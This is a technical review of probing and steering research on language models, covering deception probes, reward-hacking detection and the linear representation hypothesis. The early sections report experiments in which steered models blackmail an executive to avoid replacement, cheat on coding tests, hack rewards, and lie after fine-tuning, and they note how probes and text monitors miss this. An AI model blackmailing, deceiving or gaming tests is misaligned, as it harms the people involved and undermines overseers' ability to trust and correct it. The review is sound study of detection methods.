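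They then steered the model in two scenarios that give it an incentive to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, the model must write a function that sums a list faster than any legitimate solution can, but a formula that works only for regular sequences would pass the tests. All steering in the table has a strength of 0.05.

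| Steering | Blackmails the executive (%) | Cheats on the sum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

On seven impossible programming tasks, the model's cheating rate rose from about 5% to 70% as the steering strength along the "desperate" direction went from −0.1 to 0.1. Some of the steered transcripts showed no sign of desperation, so a monitor that read only the text could have missed the influence of the steering.

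Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced blackmail, but partly because the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead, which shows that a lower rate doesn't always mean better behaviour. Adding "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model harsher. The blackmail tests used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

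These experiments show that the directions influence behaviour, but they don't fully settle what the directions refer to. Because the researchers steered throughout the blackmail scenario, the model may have acted desperately, or it may have represented the situation as more desperate and responded accordingly. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that neither interpretation implies that the model feels anything.

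### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known deception probe on a contrast similar to the one behind persona vectors, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the probe. The training data pair factual statements, each with its end cut off, with instructions to be honest or deceptive. A linear classifier learns to tell the two conditions apart from the activations on the statement. To judge a new response, it averages its scores over the tokens. The threshold is meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

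The original result was a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code took the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled across the ordinary responses, without first averaging the scores within each response. Correcting the calibration reduced recall on the role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

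The pooled threshold can be too lax if short responses score high, even though the greater variation of single tokens compared with averages may push it towards being too strict. For example, suppose 95 responses have 200 tokens each, with no token scoring above 1, and five responses have ten tokens each, all scoring 3. The short responses supply only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, so the 99th percentile is at most 1. All five short responses exceed it, so the false-positive rate is at least 5%.

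A more basic objection is that if every "deceptive" example in the training data follows an instruction to deceive, the probe may learn to detect the instruction. It may also learn any difference in wording or topic between the two classes, because such differences are easy to read from activations. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 models on six scientific topics and found that linear boundaries consistently separated high-level meaning. The separation was clearer in deeper layers and under prompts that called for structured reasoning or aligned behaviour, even when the rest of the text stayed the same. A prompt can therefore have a linearly detectable effect on activations whether or not the model behaves as asked.

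Testing on new subject matter does not remove this worry. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography that perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the paper warns that the probe may have learned the prompt template. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varied the facts used for training and found that the choice of facts explained only 2.5% of the variance in performance. It took this as support for the view that deception probes detect intent, but the choice of facts would also matter little if the probes detected the instruction.

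*PERSONA* (2026) extracted persona vectors using prompts written by several language models, and the vectors still worked well. But all the prompts were requests for the trait or its opposite, so the result does not show whether the vectors represent the behaviour or the request for it. New prompts are a better test if they change more than the phrasing.

### One prompt for both answers

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play 15 characters whose views contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a false answer from the character and a true one from the ordinary assistant. They first tested probes on each answer with its own prompt, then placed both answers after the character's prompt so that the prompt no longer indicated which answer was true.

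They also wrote questions where the correct answer breaks an instruction. If the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's text might be "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned to separate | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Correct answer breaks a rule |
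|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Activations at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, including some where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

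All six probes look useful on separate prompts, but two fall below chance when the prompt is shared. Apart from the new probe in the last row, the two probes that barely change were trained on data in which the prompt does not reveal the label. This is strong evidence that the others relied partly on the prompt.

The last column shows a different shortcut, which is to detect disobedience instead of deception. The "deceptive" examples in the first row's training data are true statements that follow an instruction to be dishonest, so they also disobey the instruction. This probably explains why the probe ranks "[11]" as more honest than "(13)". For the probes trained on true and false replies, the false ones may also tend to be disobedient, because chat training teaches models to be honest.

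The new probe's training data includes examples in which obeying the instruction requires a false answer. Because this data targeted the confound in the last column, the probe's perfect score there is unsurprising. Its 0.98 on characters absent from its training is more informative. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but its AUROC with shared prompts was 0.17.

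The labels in these tests also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model as lying when it plays an astrologer and defends astrology, because its answer contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say and because users receive the same false content whether or not the model is playing a role. But the model is arguably not lying, so a probe that follows the character's view could be right about sincerity in role-play even though it fails this test.

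### Lies learned in training

The lies that matter most for safety would come from a model's training, without any instruction in the prompt. For their tests, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 Qwen models to hide something. One assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms for the user when translating their English sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

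It is hard to be sure that such a model is lying, because fine-tuning may teach it to recite a denial without believing otherwise. An earlier model with the same supposed secret treated the user as a man in 23% of new situations. Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief, then checked that the belief affected other tasks. In the version based on Qwen 3.6, the belief affected them in 78% of cases.

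They also built a set of prompted lies with 64 instructions to lie and 64 to be honest. The table gives medians for both settings. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognised as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
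| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe still gives higher scores to lies the model was trained to tell than to honest answers fairly often, but its threshold no longer separates the two. A threshold set on ordinary conversations evidently works poorly for questions about hidden behaviour.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, the researchers put the secret about the user's gender in an unmodified model's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore seems to cause the drop in the "Did you lie?" probe, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe fails on this sort of lie even when a prompt causes it.

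A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, scoring 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected for beliefs visible in that reasoning. On prompted lies, a comparison of 31 models with up to a trillion parameters found that all the detectors did better on more capable models. So greater capability alone doesn't seem to make probes fail, though the comparison didn't include trained lies.

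### Reward-hacking probes

Researchers can often check directly whether a model has hacked its reward. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) examined three leading open models on three agent benchmarks and found hacking in 50–96% of runs. For example, the models reasoned about hidden tests or copied solutions from memory when they were supposed to work them out.

Goodfire looked for hacking using a direction computed as the difference in means between simple synthetic examples of code. To check what the direction represented, the team found the passages of internet text that scored highest on it. One described computers that manufacturers had designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a program that cheated by hiding information in an image.

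These passages are good evidence that the direction generalises beyond code, but weaker evidence that it detects the model's own cheating, because the model is only reading about cheating. The direction might also respond when an agent reads a warning about hidden tests, or considers a shortcut and rejects it. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well and catch cases that monitors reading the model's reasoning miss. The critical comparison is between hacking runs and honest runs in which cheating comes up. Accuracy alone would mean little on a benchmark where 96% of runs involve hacking, since a probe that flagged every run would be 96% accurate.

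Basing labels on the model's behaviour avoids part of this problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) collected solutions to programming problems from a base model and from three versions that had learned to hack. An automatic check labelled every solution, regardless of what the prompt had asked for. A probe could still gain some accuracy by recognising which version wrote the solution, since the base model had not learned to hack. The reported scores are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer by its result on the test data.

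The version of the model is an even greater concern in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), which records activations from one version fine-tuned on examples of hacking and another fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning shifts activations so much in general that a classifier could tell the versions apart even on texts unrelated to hacking. Comparing hacks and honest solutions from the same version would be a cleaner test.

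### Prediction before the act

If a probe's score predicts behaviour before the model has written anything, the probe can't be detecting that behaviour in the response. The correlation of 0.87 between emotion scores at the colon and in the reply is evidence of this kind, although it comes from eight prompts.

Sofroniew and colleagues tried the same with blackmail, running six versions of the scenario 50 times each. The model blackmailed more often in versions with a higher "desperate" score at the colon, and less often in those with a higher "calm" score. Six prompts is a small sample, and because they differed in content, the score may have measured how desperate the situation sounded.

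This experiment also shows a limit on early prediction. Every run of a given prompt has the same activations at the colon, but some runs end in blackmail and others don't, because sampling is partly random. A score computed at the colon can therefore predict how often the model will blackmail, but not in which runs. Predicting individual runs requires activations from while the model reasons, when the plan may already be visible in the text.

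## Whether concepts are stored as directions

Truth probes, persona vectors and emotion vectors each use one fixed direction for one property. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models themselves store concepts as directions, would explain why this works so often. Researchers have stated the hypothesis in several ways, and evidence against one version may not count against another.

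### Two tenets, and a weak and a strong form

Suppose a model represents m features, meaning properties of the text such as its language or tone. Under the hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

The number xᵢ is the strength of feature i. For any one text, most features have strength 0. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah divides the hypothesis into two tenets. "Composition as addition" means that features combine by adding their vectors, so the activation for an informal French text contains the "informal" vector plus the "French" vector. "Intensity as scaling" means that the length of a feature's vector reflects the feature's strength, or the model's confidence that it is present. If a text probably, but not certainly, refers to Monday, the "Monday" vector should be shorter.

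Neither tenet requires a feature to be one-dimensional, although earlier definitions gave each feature a single direction. Anthropic's note treats addition and scaling as the more fundamental claim. Most methods can adapt with little change if some features need two or three dimensions, but researchers have to rethink even how to interpret a model's weights if addition or scaling fails.

The weak form of the hypothesis is that models store some features linearly, and the strong form is that they store all features linearly. A single well-established exception would refute the strong form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that many papers that invoke the hypothesis assume it to justify probes or steering, so the number of such papers is a poor measure of the evidence for it.

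### Reading a concept and changing it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept by pairs of words that differ in only one respect. *King* and *queen* are such a counterfactual pair for the concept male–female, and so are *man* and *woman*. Every word has an output vector, the row of the model's last matrix that produces the word's score. The concept has a linear representation among these vectors if the differences for all its pairs, such as queen − king and woman − man, point the same way.

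Let λ be the final activation for a text and γ(y) the output vector of the word y. The model gives y a probability proportional to e^(λ·γ(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α(λ · g)

where g is the shared direction and α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The right-hand side is the score of a linear probe with weights αg. If the pairs share a direction, that direction therefore automatically predicts which word of a pair the model prefers.

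Changing a concept generally takes a different vector from reading it. Adding v to λ changes the log-odds by α(v · g), so v must have a positive dot product with g to raise them. To leave other concepts unchanged, v must also have a dot product of 0 with each of their reading directions. Suppose the reading directions are (1, 0) for "female" and (1, 1) for "French". Adding (1, 0) raises both scores. Adding (1, −1) raises only the "female" score, and adding (0, 1) raises only the "French" score.

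Park and colleagues obtain these steering vectors from the reading directions with the formula

v = Cov(γ)⁻¹g

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This amounts to measuring angles in a new way, which they call a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Ordinary angles would not do, because training does not determine them. If we replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, all the dot products λ·γ stay the same. The model's probabilities are then identical, but the angles between its concepts differ.

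Parallel differences stay parallel under this change. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a more general theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. Whether concepts have directions is thus a better-defined question than whether those directions are perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

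Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb forms, capitals and translations, using pairs of words for each concept. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference between the two words in a pair matched the direction computed from the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The French–Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, also separated French Wikipedia text from Spanish. Adding enough of the male–female steering vector after "Long live the" made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word.

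These tests cover single words and the final layer, but most probes use activations from intermediate layers. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) removes the need for single-word pairs by using differences between activations. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the definitions to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal.

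Both papers by Park's group also report that unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that this pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Much of this is probably due to chance, because in thousands of dimensions almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular.

### More features than dimensions

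A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models handle this through superposition, storing many more features than dimensions along nearly perpendicular directions. The features interfere with each other, but only slightly as long as few are active at once.

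Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, illustrate the principle. Each has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two. If one feature is active with strength 1, it scores 1 and the others score −0.5, so a threshold of 0 identifies it correctly. If two are active, they score 0.5 each and the third scores −1, so the threshold still identifies the active features. If all three are active, their vectors cancel out and every score is 0.

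Interference is much weaker in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose we build vectors by setting each entry to 1/64 or −1/64 at random. Every vector has length 1, and the dot product of two of them is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. The probability that its size exceeds μ is at most

2e^(−4096μ²/2)

For μ = 0.1, this is about 2.6 in a billion. A set of 20,000 such vectors has 200 million pairs, so we expect at most about 0.5 pairs above the limit, which means some choice of 20,000 vectors has none. If we allow dot products of up to 0.15, the same calculation shows that ten billion vectors can fit.

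The errors add up as more features become active. When 10 other features have strength 1, the error in a feature's score is typically √10/64, or about 0.05. With 1,000 active features, it is about 0.5, half the size of the signal.

### Storing features linearly and decoding them linearly

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors aᵢ. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength to within a small error ε.

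Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions, d, a model needs for m features if at most k are active at a time. The table omits constant factors and the dependence on ε.

| Decoder | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | k log(m/k) | – |
| Linear probes | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover signals from few measurements. With either kind of decoder, d grows only with the logarithm of m, so a modest number of neurons can store a very large number of features. But d grows faster with the number of active features when the decoder is a linear probe. With a million features, going from 10 active ones to 100 multiplies the formula in the first row by 8, the number of neurons sufficient for linear probes by 100, and the number necessary for them by 40.

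The extra cost comes from interference. The score of feature i is

bᵢ · h = xᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + sum over the other active features of xⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ)

A linear probe has to work for every combination of k features, including those in which all the errors have the same sign. To keep their sum below ε, each dot product bᵢ · aⱼ should be below about ε/k. The dot products between m random vectors stay below μ in roughly (log m)/μ² dimensions, and setting μ = ε/k gives k²(log m)/ε². A nonlinear decoder can avoid this requirement by searching for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that reproduces the whole activation, which takes the interference into account.

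Most of these dimensions are needed however the vectors are chosen. The dot products bᵢ · aⱼ form an m × m matrix of rank at most d. Accurate decoding requires this matrix to have values near 1 on its diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. Garg and colleagues prove that if d is too small, some feature has at least 2k others that each interfere with its probe by more than ε/k. At least k of these others interfere with the same sign, so activating just those features pushes the error above ε.

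A linear probe can therefore fail even when a feature is stored linearly, and steering could in principle change a feature that no linear probe can read accurately. The vector that stores a feature can also differ from the one that reads it, like the two vectors for "female" above. Linear decoding can succeed even if the storage vectors of different features are almost parallel, provided that the vectors' lengths are unrestricted. These bounds assume that every feature must be readable in every possible combination. A real model can tolerate errors in rare combinations, so its capacity may be greater.

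### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few vectors from a long list, it should be possible to recover the list without labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this by rewriting each activation as

ĥ = D · max(Eh, 0)

and minimising

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

over a large collection of activations. (In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count.) Each row of E works like a linear probe for one feature, with negative scores set to 0, and the matching column of D is the vector that the feature contributes. The design therefore takes both linear storage and approximately linear decoding for granted. An SAE will produce a list of directions for any activations, so the existence of such a list is not evidence for the hypothesis.

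The lists are also incomplete. Anthropic trained an SAE with 13 million features on a version of Claude and found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude could also describe small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, which suggests that it has at least a hundred times as many features, most of them too rare for the SAE to find.

A probe needs labels and can detect only the property a researcher has chosen, whereas an SAE can find features nobody was looking for. The two approaches don't always give consistent results. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into the features of SAEs for a small Gemma model. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This result alone doesn't establish whether the steering vectors work without encoding the concepts or the SAEs divide up the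 activations differently from the way people divide up concepts.

### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, in which linear structure comes from learning to predict the next token, whatever the model's architecture. They assume that the preceding text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the ruler is royal but not the ruler's sex, which the next word, *king* or *queen*, determines.

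Suppose that the odds of male to female are the same for rulers as for people in general, in every context that leaves sex open. If f is the model's vector for such a context and g(y) is the output vector of the word y, then

f · (g(king) − g(queen)) = f · (g(man) − g(woman))

because each side is the logarithm of the same odds. The two differences have equal dot products with all of these context vectors, so they can differ only in directions that the contexts do not use. This gives parallel differences, but it requires the concept to be independent of the others, which is rarely true in language. Kings, for example, have been more common than queens.

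Their second argument avoids that requirement by looking at how training works. When a context does fix the sex as male, the probability of *queen* should be close to 0 compared with that of *king*. Write v for g(king) − g(queen), f₁ for the vector of a male context and f₀ for that of a female one. In simplified form, training then minimises

loss = e^(−v·f₁) + e^(v·f₀)

No finite v brings the loss to its minimum of 0, so v keeps growing. Each training step adds a multiple of f₁ to v and subtracts a multiple of f₀, and these steps eventually outweigh the random starting value. The difference between *man* and *woman* is trained on the same loss with the same context vectors, so it ends up pointing in the same direction as v.

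The proof covers only this part of the training problem, with one concept at a time. It assumes that every combination of concepts corresponds to its own token and that the context vectors either stay fixed or start out perpendicular to the other vectors and equally long. It also treats all the vectors as free parameters, whereas a transformer computes its context vectors. In simulations of the full problem with three to seven concepts, difference vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, vectors for matching concepts, such as French–Spanish in sentences and in single words, were more similar than vectors for non-matching concepts, but much less similar than in the simulations. Like Park and colleagues' definitions, the theory concerns the vectors at the model's output, so it is only indirect evidence about a truth direction in a middle layer.

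### Days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude don't qualify, because they can vary independently and are better described as two features. The researchers grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions and inspected what each group represented. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months formed circles in calendar order.

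A linear probe can still read a circle if it has two outputs instead of one. The researchers numbered the days α and trained the probe to predict

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

from the activation. They then tested whether the models use the circle to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The experimenters moved the activation at the day's name to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about as many as by guessing.

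The same experiment also compares SAEs with ordinary probes. At layer 8 of Mistral, where both were fitted, moving the day within the plane found by the SAE put the new answer 2.01 points ahead of the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary probe. At layer 6, without refitting, the SAE's plane still gave a lead of 2.32 points, while the ordinary probe had almost no effect. The SAE may have found a more stable feature, but the comparison covers only one feature in one model.

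The circle shows that not every feature lies on a single line, but it is compatible with both tenets of the hypothesis. Each day still has its own direction within the plane, and its vector can be added to others and vary in length. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense.

It is less clear whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday, as though the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts to clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less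 than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance along a separate early–late direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also wrote sentences in which the day was uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." When the two days were equally likely, the activation stayed close to the direction of one of them but was 21–27% nearer to the centre than when the day was certain. This fits quite well with the idea that scaling represents a concept's intensity, but less well with the idea that concepts combine by addition, because the sum of a weaker "Monday" and a weaker "Tuesday" would lie between the two directions.

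### Memory stored by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a clearer exception in a different kind of network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads one token at a time and keeps all its memory in one vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, they trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

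The smallest networks used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred and indicated its position by magnitude. Suppose the token *a* has the vector (1, 0), *b* has (0, 1), and the three positions have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence *a, b, a* then becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest number identifies the first token as *a*. Subtracting its vector leaves (0.01, 0.1), where the larger number identifies the second token as *b*. Subtracting that token's vector leaves (0.01, 0), which identifies the third token as *a*. Csordás and colleagues compare this process to peeling an onion. No linear probe can read the third token directly, because the first two have a much larger effect on any score.

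The researchers tested this account by trying to replace one remembered token with another in three ways and checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence. In two of the methods, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. In the third, they added the difference between two token vectors, scaled according to position. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

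| Units in the network | Subspace per position (%) | Subspace per pair (%) | Scaled token vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Networks with 48 or 64 units solved the task at least 95% of the time, but the linear edits almost never worked on them. Neither linear probes nor nonlinear MLP probes could decode the whole sequence from the 64-unit networks. Decoding succeeded only when the probe removed each token before reading the next. The scaled edits also work on large networks, where each position has its own subspace, so their success alone does not show that a network stores positions by magnitude.

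This refutes the strong form as a claim about all neural networks, but it is weak evidence about language models. The networks used linear storage when they had enough room, and the onion code only suits a memory that the network reads in order. Csordás and colleagues argue that language models may also be short of room, because they have to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small residual stream, but they did not test any transformers.

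### One vector with four effects

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tested the two tenets on ordinary language models. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single steering vector for four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. The vector was added at four strengths, and each strength steered the model towards only one task, a different one each time. According to the tenet of intensity as scaling, a larger multiple should have produced more of the same behaviour.

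In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task, rather than combining the first two as it should if composition works by addition.

These vectors could be criticised as artificial, because gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for a vector with strange effects, and the model may never produce anything like it by itself. Hewitt sees no reason to regard the alternatives as more natural, because an average of activations is also an odd object in such a high-dimensional space. Vectors trained by gradient descent also tend to steer better than differences in means while preserving text quality. Hewitt thinks anyone who cares about the distinction should define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes these vectors, and accepts that such a definition may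 exist.

One option is to count an activation as natural only if ordinary text produces one close to it. Gupta and colleagues used a similar standard when they checked whether natural text fills the gaps between weekdays. This might exclude Hewitt's vectors, but it would also exclude much ordinary steering, which often pushes activations further than any text would.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments test how the model responds to a vector, and the response can be nonlinear even if storage is linear. Suppose a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1. One behaviour starts when the score along a exceeds 1. Another starts when the score along b exceeds 3, and it suppresses the first. Adding 2(a + b) then produces only the first behaviour and adding 4(a + b) only the second, although each feature has an ordinary direction. Thresholds can also explain the strange sum, if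 each of the two vectors contains a little of a third feature and only their sum contains enough to trigger it. Hewitt's results therefore do not refute the hypothesis as a claim about storage, and Hewitt agrees that some directions may be truly linear.

They are much stronger evidence against using the hypothesis to predict what an intervention will do. Directions found in more common ways can have unpredictable effects too, as the "angry" vector and the factuality direction showed. Hewitt also cites two studies in which it was difficult to steer reliably towards several concepts at once.

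How well steering works depends partly on the concept. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the differences between positive and negative training examples point in similar directions, and when the two classes are well separated. Researchers can measure both before steering, so they don't have to assume that a concept has a usable direction.

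## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A model could store a property along a clean direction and never do anything with it. Researchers who report an accurate probe nevertheless tend to describe the property as part of how the model works, and they rarely spell out the steps in between. The reasoning seems to be roughly this:

1. A linear probe predicts the property on new examples better than suitable controls do.
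2. The activation therefore carries the property in linear form.
3. Later layers read activations through linear maps, so they can read the property as well.
4. Training produced this arrangement, and the model uses whatever training has produced and later layers can read.

If all of this held, an accurate probe would show that the model uses the property. Each step is plausible, but each can fail.

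### Where the inference can break

Beating a control rules out only the explanations that the control tests. A control task, for example, would not have revealed that some deception probes had learned to detect an instruction. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) doubt that probing can determine which correlated property an activation carries, or how many such properties there are.

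Later layers read activations through linear maps, but each map picks up only the directions to which it gives nonzero weight. In an invented model whose activations have three numbers, an early layer sets the third number to 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, and the next layer reads the activation with the two rows of weights in the table.

| Word | Activation | Read with (1, 2, 0) | Read with (3, −1, 0) |
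|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 1, −1) | 6 | 11 |
| cats | (4, 1, 1) | 6 | 11 |
| car | (2, 3, −1) | 8 | 3 |
| cars | (2, 3, 1) | 8 | 3 |

A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) identifies plurals without error, even on new words. It would also be more accurate than a probe on an untrained copy of the model, whose early layer has not learned to set the third number. But the next layer computes the same two values for *cat* and *cats*. If all later rows of weights, including those of the output matrix, also have a 0 in third place, the distinction cannot influence the output, even though a probe can read it.

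Real models are unlikely to contain a direction as invisible as this. In the smallest GPT-2, every MLP block measures the activation along 3,072 directions, four times the activation's number of dimensions. However, a block may pick up a property without passing it on, because the nonlinear function flattens the difference to almost nothing or the contributions of several neurons cancel out. This may have happened in the small transformers trained on brackets, whose performance hardly changed when researchers removed the direction for nesting depth. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case. Linear maps could recover a concept's broader category in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the same directions often had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

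The assumption that models use what training has produced is harder to test, because the test requires a property known to be useless for the task. Ravichander and colleagues created such a property for networks that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set of about 70,000 sentence pairs, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes on one of the networks still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on equally many ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

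Most of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When they started with random word vectors instead, the two figures were 63.1% and 63.8%. In another experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although the *c* was irrelevant to the correct answer.

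None of these networks was a transformer, and the probes were small MLPs rather than linear. The comparison with language models is also imperfect because hardly any property of a text is useless for predicting text. But language models probably also tend to keep information that arrives with the input unless they need the space for something else. Networks with fewer hidden units did equally well on the strings but encoded the *c* less. Decodability may therefore be somewhat better evidence of use in a model with few dimensions to spare.

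A property can also be most useful early in training but remain decodable afterwards. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied training snapshots of two open models from the Pythia family. The smaller model's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies after 256 of 143,000 training steps, and the larger model's after 128. Both models' predictions then moved away from those frequencies, but probes could still read a word's frequency from the activations throughout the rest of training.

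This does not show that the models stopped using frequency, which is still a sensible starting point for a prediction. In the larger model, the loss later became relatively more sensitive again to changes along the probe's direction. But Wang and colleagues warn against citing this sensitivity as evidence that the model uses frequency.

### Erasing a property

Erasure is a more direct test. If a model uses a property, removing it from the activations should make the output worse. Barez and colleagues note that this test requires a way to remove the property without damaging the rest of the activation.

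The most common procedure has been iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project the classifier's weight vector out of every activation, so that this classifier can no longer distinguish them. With more than two labels, there is a weight vector for each label.
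3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until no classifier does better than always giving the most common label.

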